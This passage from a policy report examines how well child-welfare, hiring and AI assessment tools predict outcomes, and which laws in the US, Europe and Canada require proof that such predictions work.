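Screeners in Larimer did not follow the scores either, but children there seem to have done better. This is possible because a score can change what a team discusses without determining the team's decision. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, similarly conclude that a tool's effects depend on how an agency uses it as well as on its accuracy.

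This complicates the case for a predictability screen. A regulator who applied the English pass mark would have blocked the Larimer tool, since even families with its top score had only a 48% predicted chance of removal. A less strict regulator might approve a more accurate tool and find that caseworkers ignored most of its scores. If they disregard mid-range scores, better predictions for those families, about whom staff are often least sure, won't affect decisions. A regulator can't detect either problem from accuracy figures alone and would need a trial in the agency that plans to use the tool.

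### Which agencies still use such tools

The ACLU's audit reports that agencies in at least 11 US states were using predictive tools in 2021, and that agencies in at least 26 states had considered them. Illinois stopped using a commercial product, Rapid Safety Feedback, in 2017, after the head of its child-welfare agency said that it did not seem to be predicting much. Oregon, which modelled its screening tool on Allegheny's, dropped it in 2022. Grimon and Mills cite Oregon as an example of states holding back because of concerns about bias. Of the two states, only Illinois stopped for a reason relevant to a predictability screen.

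Allegheny, Larimer and Douglas counties have kept their tools or were still using them when Allegheny published its review in 2024. In *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (March 2026), the US Administration for Children and Families urged states to replace checklists with predictive models. By August it was also funding demonstration projects, according to Mathematica's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026).

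New York City uses its scores at a later stage, once a family is under investigation. The Administration for Children's Services built its first models after the deaths of two children and trained them on cases from 2009 to 2017, according to Just Tech's *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*. The agency monitors families with high scores more closely and uses scores to judge whether a family is ready to leave support services. One model uses 279 facts, including the family's neighbourhood. Several lawyers and parents first heard of that model from reporters working on The Markup's *The NYC algorithm deciding which families are under watch for child abuse* (2025).

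The city now has six such algorithms, according to Defector's critical account, *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing*. The yearly disclosures that city law requires don't explain in detail what data the algorithms learned from or how caseworkers use them. Without that information, outsiders can't test whether the scores predict harm to children or only what the agency is likely to do.

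## How well can job performance be predicted?

Employers have used hiring tests for more than a century, and for much of that time psychologists have compared the scores with job performance. Their results give regulators strong baselines for judging new AI tools. The best conventional methods predict performance clearly better than chance, but they leave most of the differences in performance between workers unexplained.

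The usual target, a supervisor's rating of overall performance, is vague. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that many studies don't specify what the rating covers, such as whether it includes helping colleagues as well as doing assigned tasks.

### Validity coefficients and their two corrections

Personnel psychologists report a validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores on a selection method and a measure of their performance. A coefficient of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly. Researchers usually apply two corrections to the raw coefficient, and both tend to raise it.

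Ratings are noisy. Two supervisors often rate the same worker differently, and their disagreement hides part of any real link between the score and performance. Psychologists measure this agreement with a reliability coefficient, on which 1 is perfect, and Sackett and colleagues use an average of 0.60 for performance ratings. The correction is:

corrected correlation = r / √reliability

A test with a raw correlation of 0.25 therefore has a corrected correlation of 0.25 / √0.60 = 0.32, which estimates how closely the test would match ratings without noise. An employer who checks the test against real ratings will still see about 0.25.

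The other correction concerns applicants the employer turned away, whose performance nobody can observe. This is the selective-labels problem again. Just as detaining high scorers can make a bail tool look worse than it is, hiring only high scorers lowers the correlation among a firm's staff. Psychologists call this range restriction. Let U be the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the hires' scores. Then:

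corrected correlation = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

If U is 1.5, the 0.32 above becomes 0.46. If U is 1, it stays at 0.32.

For more than two decades, the standard summary of this research was a 1998 paper by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which gave cognitive ability tests a validity of 0.51. In 2022, Sackett and three co-authors argued that many of its figures were too high because researchers had overcorrected for range restriction, which occurs when the people hired have a narrower spread of scores than the applicants. The size of the correction depends on U, the ratio of the applicants' spread to the employees' spread. Researchers can calculate U only if they have applicants' scores, which usually come from predictive studies, in which a firm tests applicants and measures their performance later. But about 80% of the studies were concurrent, meaning that researchers tested people who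 already had the job. Firms had almost never hired those people on the basis of the new test, so their scores were spread nearly as widely as applicants' and U was close to 1. Earlier researchers had still applied the large U from predictive studies to all the studies.

The table gives the estimates from both papers. The last column is the value that validity exceeds in about nine settings out of ten.

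| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in 9 of 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a guide, now rank first among predictors of job performance. Their validity varies widely, from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, so an employer can't assume that its own interviews reach the average of 0.42. Sackett and colleagues think part of this variation comes from how carefully organisations design and run their methods.

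Employers can also combine methods. Under the new estimates, the best weighted mix of six common ones, including structured interviews, cognitive tests and integrity tests, has a validity of 0.61. Without the cognitive test, the validity is 0.56.

### The critics' replies

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, dispute the advice against correcting concurrent studies and describe conditions in which range restriction distorts those studies too. Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen, but only if a firm hired no more than a tenth of its applicants, using a method whose scores correlated above 0.70 with the new test. They find it implausible that the typical study met these conditions. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, they favour the correction wherever researchers have the necessary data, but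 add that many studies don't record how the firm chose its staff.

Ones and Viswesvaran argued that range restriction must be similar in predictive and concurrent studies because cognitive tests have similar raw correlations in both. Sackett and his co-authors answered in *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* that the comparison suffers from loose terminology, some of which they had used themselves. Other critics object that the 2022 estimates don't account for each job's complexity.

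Settling the argument would require records of the applicants' scores and of how the firms chose among them, and many of these studies lack those records. The true validity of cognitive tests in the old data could therefore be above 0.31. This uncertainty matters less to a regulator than to psychologists, because the dispute is mainly about the correction, and the raw correlations are low. Griebe and colleagues, whose work Sackett and colleagues cite, pooled 113 cognitive-test studies from this century and found an average correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.23 after both corrections. Some practitioners told Sackett and colleagues that the lower estimates were a relief, because their own checks had never matched the old estimates.

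### What a correlation means for hiring

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for. With a correlation of 0.42, a structured interview accounts for about 18% of the variation in performance between workers. A cognitive test accounts for about 10% if its correlation is 0.31, and about 5% if it is 0.23.

These shares sound too small to be useful, but an employer doesn't need to predict each person's exact performance. It needs to choose better people than it would by chance. If scores and performance both follow bell curves and the firm hires the top half of its applicants, the share of hires who turn out to be above-average performers is:

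share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The formula gives 64% at a validity of 0.42 and 60% at 0.31, compared with 50% if the firm chose at random. "Above average" here means above the average of all applicants, including those the firm rejects.

The gain also depends on how choosy the employer can be. H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell showed this in 1939 with tables that are still in use. Their inputs are the validity, the share of applicants the firm hires, and the base rate, which here is the share of all applicants who would do the job well. The figures below come from the same calculation, with a base rate of one half in the first three columns of results and one fifth in the last.

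| Share of applicants hired | Validity 0.19, base rate 50% | Validity 0.31, base rate 50% | Validity 0.42, base rate 50% | Validity 0.42, base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 54% | 56% | 23% |
| 50% | 56% | 60% | 64% | 29% |
| 10% | 63% | 71% | 79% | 45% |

A firm that must hire eight of every ten applicants gains little from even the best interview. With a structured interview, 56% of its hires succeed, compared with 63% at a firm that hires one in ten using an unstructured interview. Where good performers are rare, a selective firm more than doubles its success rate, but more than half of its hires are still not good performers.

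An employer's gain from a selection method is a poor measure of how fairly or accurately the method treats any one applicant. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 500 of them would do well, and the firm hires 100 using an interview with a validity of 0.42. About 79 of the hires do well, 29 more than if the firm had hired at random. But the firm also turns away about 421 people who would have done well, though most of those rejections are unavoidable because it has only 100 jobs.

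Makers of AI tools often report an AUC, so converting these results to AUCs makes them easier to compare with those tools. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a validity of 0.42 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.69 for telling above-average performers from the rest, and 0.31 to about 0.64.

### HireVue's figures

HireVue sells employers software that scores recorded video interviews and short games. The AUCs of 0.68 to 0.81 mentioned earlier come from *HireVue's Assessment Science*, a white paper by four HireVue staff (Leutner, Liff and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes these results as examples from interview assessments in a range of industries.

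| Job | Outcome | Initial sample | AUC | Raw correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Safety behaviour | 710 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Call-centre reservation sales | Sales performance | 404 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Retail sales associates | One-year retention | 696 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Technology sales representatives | Sales performance | 380 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Flight attendants | Hiring outcomes | 53,194 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
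| Tutors | Client ratings | 6,345 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The highest AUC is for "hiring outcomes", which presumably means whether the applicant got the job. A model that predicts this has learned what recruiters like, which may or may not be what makes a good flight attendant. Wang and colleagues give one-year retention as the flight attendants' target, but HireVue's table lists it for the retail staff. Retention has the lowest AUC and the longest stated time horizon.

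The remaining four figures concern behaviour at work, and they are respectable. Without the correction for noisy ratings, the structured interview's 0.42 becomes at most 0.33, and HireVue's raw correlations for safety, sales and client ratings include some above that and some below. But HireVue's own staff chose the examples, two of the four samples had only about 400 people, and the driver study was concurrent. An AUC also requires a yes-or-no outcome, and HireVue does not state in the white paper where it drew the line between good and poor sales.

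*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, a later study by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, mostly HireVue staff, covered samples from five organisations. It found an uncorrected validity of 0.24, lower than every correlation in the table.

According to HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement*, its main products now turn each answer into text, ignoring the candidate's face and tone of voice, and score the text on competencies such as teamwork or problem solving. HireVue trained the software on 99,411 evaluations by human experts. On answers not used in training, the software's scores had an average correlation of 0.69 with the experts' scores, which shows that it imitates trained interviewers well. The statement gives no comparable figure for job performance, though the company notes that employers can later compare interview scores with the performance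 of the people they hired.

Agreement with experts is useful because structured interviews have some validity, but the software loses part of that validity. If the experts' scores correlated 0.42 with performance, and the software's scores captured nothing about performance beyond what they share with the experts' scores, the software's validity would be about 0.69 (its correlation with the experts) × 0.42 = 0.29.

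### Other automated assessments

*Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, a study hosted on Amazon's research site, found the same gap. Software scored employees' spoken answers to a simulated task. Its scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.74 with human scores, but only at 0.08 to 0.21 with supervisors' ratings of the employees' work, or 0.17 to 0.25 after correction. Adding the software's scores to the existing assessments explained another 2.8% of the variation in ratings.

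Some vendors sell software that infers personality from interviews. Hickman and colleagues found only mixed evidence that it works, according to the *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists. Even if the software worked, it would not help employers much. Conscientiousness is the best predictor of performance among the five broad personality traits, and ordinary tests of it have a validity of only 0.21 in Sackett and colleagues' summary.

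The most accurate predictions come from Mexico. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) covers three large employers of warehouse workers, drivers, café staff and shop assistants. A hiring platform asked new employees 42 questions over WhatsApp, such as whether they find it easy to follow instructions, and recorded who was still employed after 90 days. The researchers trained a separate model for each firm to predict this from the answers alone. The AUCs were 0.86, 0.89 and 0.91, higher than for any of the reoffending or child-welfare tools described earlier. The best method combined many decision trees, and a plain regression did substantially worse.

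At the other two firms, however, each model did no better than chance. All three models also ranked the same 172,242 later applications, and their rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.11. A hiring tool that works at one employer may therefore not work at another, even when both use the same questionnaire to fill similar low-paid jobs.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the high AUCs. Staying for 90 days isn't the same as doing the job well. The researchers tested the models on other people from the same group of hires, not on people the firms hired later. When they trained two models on separate halves of one firm's data, the models' rankings of later applicants correlated at only 0.38 to 0.45, which is surprisingly low for models this accurate. And the first employees answered the questions after the firm had chosen them by other means, so they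 had less reason than applicants to make themselves look good.

### An experiment with AI interviewers

For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the largest experiment on AI in hiring, Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to the recruiting trade publication ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). In every group, human recruiters decided whom to hire based on the interviews and a standardised test.

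Professional recruiters had forecast that the AI interviews would do worse. Instead, job offers rose by 12%, job starts by 18% and retention after 30 days by 17%, according to the paper's abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *AI-led job interviews* (2025). The percentages for starts and retention both count all applicants, and since they are almost equal, new starters were about as likely as before to stay a month. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version reports that the productivity of hired workers did not fall.

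That benefit fits the older research. The transcripts showed that the AI agent's interviews were more structured and consistent than the recruiters', while still responding to what each applicant said. But a regulator could not use the experiment as evidence that AI can predict performance, because people made the predictions. Thirty days is also too short to show much about how well someone will do the job, even in a job with high turnover.

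### Does validity fall with time?

Firms usually hope to keep good employees for years, but most of the evidence covers far shorter periods. Researchers in a concurrent study collect the scores and the ratings at about the same time, so the time horizon is roughly zero. About 80% of the studies behind the standard estimates are concurrent, so a validity of 0.42 mostly describes how well interviews identify people who are already good at the job. Among the AI studies above, the longest stated horizon is HireVue's one year, and the target was whether people stayed.

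Validity could rise or fall as the horizon lengthens. People learn, lose interest, change managers or fall ill, which an interviewer can't foresee. But averaging results over a longer period reduces the effect of short-term luck, which can make performance easier to predict. Range restriction also grows over time in a study that follows one group of hires, because workers who quit or get fired have no third-year rating, and the researcher can compare only those who stayed.

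Jobs also change. Griebe and colleagues suggest that cognitive tests have lower validity in studies from this century because there are fewer manufacturing jobs and more teamwork, so performance ratings now reflect social skills as well as the quantity and quality of output. An employer that relied on a validation study from the 1970s would overestimate how well the test predicts performance today.

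### Language models that read CVs

Employers now use general-purpose language models to compare CVs. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that earlier accuracy tests checked whether the models agreed with human ratings or picked the people a firm had already hired. Neither test shows whether the chosen candidates went on to do better work.

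Castleman and colleagues tried to avoid human judgement. From 186 job advertisements they generated pairs of CVs in which one candidate had one to three more of the listed qualifications than the other. They then asked nine models to pick the better candidate or decline to choose. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of them, picked correctly in 96% of pairs. When the candidates differed by only one qualification, it scored 87% to 93% and GPT-4o mini scored 50% to 59%, depending on which model had written the CVs. For most models, the great majority of errors were refusals to choose. On CVs that real people had posted online, the models' scores were 9 percentage points lower on average.

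All nine models are at least a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. But even a perfect score would show only that a model can read a CV and match it to an advertisement. The test counts the candidate with more of the listed qualifications as the better one. Castleman and colleagues give years of experience as an example of a relevant qualification, yet in Sackett and colleagues' summary its validity is 0.07. A model could pick the more experienced applicant every time and do hardly better than chance at finding the better worker. Castleman and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient for validity in real hiring.

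Newer products combine language models with live interviews, and their makers test them in similar ways. HireVue's *Our science* web page describes checks that its AI Interviewer asks job-relevant questions, treats candidates alike and scores them consistently. It lists consistent scoring under validity. Validity requires consistent scoring, but a tool can score candidates consistently and still be wrong about them.

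Zhao and Wei (2026) make the same distinction in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of research on AI recruitment up to September 2026. They write that a model's better results on a company's private records are evidence about the task the researchers set, which may be predicting who will click on an advertisement or get an interview, and do not prove that the company hires better people.

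An employer with a few hundred past hires could run the missing test cheaply by having the model score their old CVs and comparing the scores with the performance ratings already on file. With 400 people, the estimated correlation would be accurate to within about 0.1, enough to tell a validity of 0.3 from zero. The result would describe only people the firm hired, and it would need checking again at any other employer.

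## Which laws already require proof that a prediction works?

No general law requires employers to check whether a hiring tool predicts anything. American employment law comes close, but only for tests that reject one group much more often than another. In 2026 the federal government began to dismantle the rules on how employers should prove that their tests work. Laws on credit, prisons, medical tests and lie detectors require other kinds of proof, and some go further.

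### From Griggs to the Uniform Guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Before the law took effect, Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, employed Black workers only in its lowest-paid department. On the day it took effect, the company began requiring new recruits to its better-paid departments to pass two standardised tests, of general intelligence and mechanical comprehension. It already required a high school diploma for those departments, although white workers hired before that rule were doing the same jobs well without one.

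In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that a job requirement that disproportionately excludes a protected group is illegal if it has no demonstrated link to job performance, even if the employer had good intentions. Lawyers call this form of discrimination disparate impact. The Court wrote that tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

Congress added the disparate impact test to Title VII in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

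The courts soon had to decide what counts as proof. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its tests with a study in which an industrial psychologist, shortly before the trial, compared workers' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had meant by a better worker. The study also covered mostly experienced white workers in senior jobs, whereas the mill was testing inexperienced applicants, many of them Black, for junior ones. Vague targets and unrepresentative samples are still problems in research on hiring tools.

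In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, replaced two conflicting sets of rules with the *Uniform guidelines on employee selection procedures*. Under the Guidelines, an employer can validate a test in one of three ways. Criterion-related validation uses data to show that scores predict or correlate with important parts of the job. Content validation shows that the test is a representative sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. Construct validation shows that the test measures a trait, such as leadership, and that the trait matters for the job.

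The choice matters for AI tools because the Guidelines don't accept content validation for tests of intelligence, personality or judgement. A company that sells a personality score inferred from a video interview would need data on job performance or a much harder study of the trait itself. The Guidelines also don't accept advertising, testimonials or a test's reputation as evidence.

They set no minimum accuracy. A test normally passes if its correlation with performance is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, which depends on the size of the study as well as the strength of the link. With 400 workers, a correlation of about 0.10 is enough. By the formula in the last section, if a firm hired the top half of applicants on such a test, 53% of its hires would be above average, compared with 50% if it chose at random. The drafters warned that agencies would look closely at a low correlation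 from a large study if the test also had a large adverse impact, their term for a substantially different rate of selection.

Agencies usually apply the four-fifths rule to decide whether a difference in pass rates is substantial. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and software passes 200 of the men and 150 of the women. The women's pass rate of 30% is three-quarters of the men's 40%, so the employer would have to validate the software. If it had passed 160 women, their rate would be four-fifths of the men's, and the agencies generally wouldn't require validation.

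The largest gap between employment law and a predictability screen is that American employers don't have to prove that hiring software works unless it disadvantages a protected group. Software that scored applicants at random would tend to pass men and women at the same rate, so the employer would not have to prove that it worked. An employer could also buy a model that works only at another firm, like the Mexican retention models described earlier, and would have no duty to find out unless the model's errors fell more heavily on a protected group. Even when the duty applies, a rejected applicant has to show the disparity first, and few applicants know how the software scored everyone else.

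### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026 EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether her agency's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel replied on 9 June that it was not, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

The lawyers argue that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer who wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to adjust its decisions by race. Their main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had broken Title VII. The lawyers reason that the government may not push employers into discrimination that it could not practise itself.

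To avoid that result, they read the statute narrowly, so that a disparate impact matters only where it suggests intentional discrimination. They presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related. On their reading, an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" could break the law. An employer could probably meet that standard for an AI interview score without ever comparing the scores with anyone's later work.

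The lawyers also object that validation is burdensome. They count 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and agree with a law professor that the requirements are "incomprehensible" to the typical employer. One item is an account of any corrections for noisy ratings or restricted range, and personnel psychologists still dispute those corrections. The complaint is fair, since few small firms could run such a study alone. But an employer needs only one kind of study, and can sometimes use one done elsewhere for a job with much the same duties.

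The constitutional argument depends on what triggers the requirement for proof. Under the Guidelines, an employer can avoid validation by equalising its pass rates, and the lawyers object to that incentive. If a law required evidence for every hiring score, whatever its effect on different groups, equalising pass rates would not exempt the employer. A predictability screen written that way should avoid this objection, but it would strengthen the objection to cost.

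Former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination, because its original text prohibits practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They also say the opinion relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo concurrence in the New Haven case and on a 2026 decision about drawing electoral districts. They think the opinion would let employers use AI tools that nobody has properly validated.

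Their strongest point is that presuming tests to be job-related favours the employer and brings back much of a rule that Congress replaced in 1991. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1989 that the worker must persuade the court that a practice lacks a business justification, and Congress moved that burden to the employer. Burrows returned to the subject in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), where she writes that the question for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

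Federal agencies have acted on the opinion at different speeds. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its rules for federal hiring, effective 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. It kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on a job analysis. That requirement covers every employment practice of a federal agency, regardless of its effect on any group. So the government still has a broader duty to justify its own tests than the one it is trying to loosen for private employers.

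The EEOC plans to rescind its own copy of the Guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, and a separate proposal to end the related record-keeping duties. By late October the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule had appeared by early December, so the Guidelines still applied to private employers.

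The EEOC had already stopped investigating complaints based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the agency also voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on how employers should treat applicants' criminal records.

### What survives the Guidelines

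Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the instructions for proving that a test works, but the duty to prove it would remain in the statute. The Guidelines never had the force of a statute, because Title VII lets the EEOC issue binding rules only on procedure, records and reporting, as the EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) acknowledges. They became influential because judges followed them, and judges may continue to do so. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts either, and workers can still sue.

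Some case law is closer to a predictability screen than the Guidelines are. In *El v. SEPTA* (2007), a man who drove disabled passengers in Philadelphia lost his job because of a murder conviction from 40 years earlier, when he was 15. The federal appeals court held that a hiring policy based on criminal records must accurately distinguish applicants who pose an unacceptable risk from those who don't. The transit authority won because its experts testified that people with violent convictions never become as low-risk as people with no record, and the driver offered no expert to contradict them.

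Other federal laws stay in place. The Justice Department's opinion does not cover age discrimination. In May 2025, a judge in California let older applicants pursue a nationwide claim that Workday's hiring software had screened them out. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a single applicant can challenge a test that screens them out because of a disability, without group statistics, and the employer must then show that the test is job-related.

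California's employment regulations adopt the 1978 Guidelines by reference, so their standards will probably remain in force there as state law. The state's rules on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, confirm that the same law covers AI tools. They also require employers to keep the systems' data for four years, which gives a rejected applicant records to examine. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, but the auditor compares pass rates between groups and doesn't check whether high scorers do better work.

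### Sound methods for credit scores

American credit rules require lenders to have proof that a scoring system works, even if no one has complained of unfair treatment, but only when the system uses applicants' age. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids lenders to count an applicant's age against them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, lets a lender use age in a scoring formula if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", but the formula may not penalise applicants aged 62 or over.

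Under the regulation's definition of that phrase, the lender must build the system by comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, and must develop it to assess creditworthiness. The lender must validate the system by accepted statistical methods, then revalidate it periodically and adjust it to keep its predictive ability. A lender may buy a system from someone else, but must validate it on its own customers once it has enough of them. A system that fails that validation no longer meets the definition.

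These conditions address several faults described in earlier sections, such as the Dutch probation service's failure to refit a borrowed formula to its own cases. But the definition sets no minimum accuracy, and a lender whose system fails to meet it may continue lending as long as it does not score age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's November 2025 proposal to remove disparate impact from Regulation B would not change the definition of a sound scoring system.

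German law requires sound statistics for a wider set of scores. Section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act covers any probability of a person's future behaviour that a business uses to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract with them. The business may use such a score only if a scientifically recognised mathematical and statistical method shows that the data behind it are relevant to the predicted behaviour. It may not base the score on addresses alone.

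The clause requires each fact to have a proven link with the outcome, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy of the score. With records on millions of borrowers, a company could prove a link for a fact that barely improves the predictions.

A case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, put the clause in doubt. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) if the lender relied heavily on it. The GDPR allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises them. The judges left the German court to decide whether section 31 is a valid law of that kind.

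The German government proposed in 2024 to replace the section with a longer one on scoring, but the bill lapsed when that parliament ended. The underlying requirement may outlast the section because the European judges, relying on the GDPR's preamble, listed appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures among the safeguards that any national law authorising automated decisions should contain.

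### Relevance in French hiring

Article L1221-8 of the French Labour Code requires every method of assessing job candidates, including a conversation, to be relevant (*pertinente*) to its purpose. Employers must tell candidates about a method before using it. A neighbouring article requires any information employers request to have a direct and necessary link with the job or the candidate's professional abilities.

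The rules date from 1992, when French employers commonly sent applicants' handwriting to graphologists. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary gave handwriting analysis a validity of 0.02, so a court that treated relevance as predictive validity would have to reject it. The Code does not define relevance that way, and it doesn't specify what kind of study is needed, how accurate a method must be, or who should test it.

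A relevance requirement is therefore broad but weak. A judge can see that a question about a candidate's marriage has nothing to do with driving a forklift, but can't tell just by looking whether an AI interview score predicts job performance.

### Validation for the people scored

Courts reviewing prison and sentencing tools have focused on whether a tool works for the kind of person it scores. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. Canadian law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information about prisoners that it uses is as accurate as possible.

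In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken this duty. It had known since 2000 of concerns that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners but kept using them without investigating. Ewert did not have to prove his own scores were wrong. The judges rejected his constitutional claims and did not order the service to abandon the tools. They said it must at least study whether the tools work for Indigenous prisoners, and might have to stop using them if they do not.

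Two years earlier, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court took a more permissive view. Eric Loomis received six years in prison for fleeing police and driving a car without its owner's consent, after a judge considered a COMPAS report that rated him high risk. He argued that the company's secrecy about its formula stopped him from challenging the score. The court upheld the sentence because the judge had other reasons for it.

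The court did set conditions on using the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Any report that contains a score must include warnings that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet completed a study validating the tool for Wisconsin, and that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high risk. A judge who reads these warnings still can't tell how wrong the score might be. The court could have required the state to validate the tool.

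The First Step Act of 2018 requires the attorney general to review and validate PATTERN, the prediction tool used in federal prisons, every year, publish the result and look for unwarranted differences between demographic groups. This is why PATTERN's accuracy is much better documented than that of most commercial tools. However, the Act sets no minimum accuracy and did not suspend the tool when the yearly reviews fell behind.

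### Proof before sale

European Union Regulation 2017/746 requires makers of medical tests on samples such as blood to prove that a test works before they sell it. The regulation divides the evidence into three parts, and this division is useful for any predictability screen.

Scientific validity is the link between what the test measures and a disease or bodily state. Analytical performance is how correctly the test makes that measurement. Clinical performance is how well the results match the condition in the people the manufacturer intends the test for. A test could measure a blood protein perfectly but lack scientific validity because the protein has nothing to do with the disease.

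The same division would suit hiring software that reads facial expressions. The vendor might show that the software detects smiles correctly, which is analytical performance. It would also have to show that smiling in an interview is linked with later job performance, and better smile detection could not supply that evidence. The CV-reading language models described earlier lack the same kind of evidence.

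Manufacturers can support scientific validity with published studies, expert consensus or their own trials, and must keep the evidence up to date while the test is on sale. The regulation's measures of clinical performance include positive predictive value and sensitivity, the medical names for precision and recall. It covers forecasts as well as diagnoses, including tests of a person's predisposition to a disease or likely response to a treatment. An independent body reviews the evidence for all but the lowest-risk tests.

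The regulation sets no single pass mark either. Manufacturers justify the amount of evidence they think their test needs, and the reviewer accepts or rejects the argument. The regulation took effect in 2022, but too few tests passed review in time, so a 2024 amendment lets many older tests stay on sale under the previous rules until deadlines that range from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029.

### Claims of accuracy and a ban on lie detectors

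American vendors who advertise an accuracy figure need evidence for it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an unsupported claim as deceptive, whatever the product. In 2025 it finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised that its software could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, barely better than a coin toss. The order bars Workado from making claims about the software's effectiveness without reliable evidence.

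An FTC order can also undo sales. Evolv sold security scanners to schools and claimed that they could detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. Under a 2024 settlement, it had to let some of the schools cancel their contracts. The agency has since softened its approach to AI in one respect, setting aside an order against Rytr, a writing assistant, in December 2025. That order concerned fake customer reviews, not accuracy.

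A company can avoid this law by claiming less. Workado was vulnerable because it published a number that someone could check. Eightfold's "predicted degree of match" includes no such number, but employers who buy the software may still use the score as a forecast. The FTC also has to find the claim and show that it misled people, so a vendor can sell an unvalidated product for years before anyone asks for evidence.

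The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally prohibits private employers from requiring or requesting lie-detector tests. In 1983, a research review by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found some evidence that polygraphs detect lies about a specific crime better than chance, though with substantial errors. It found no research that established their validity for screening employees in general.

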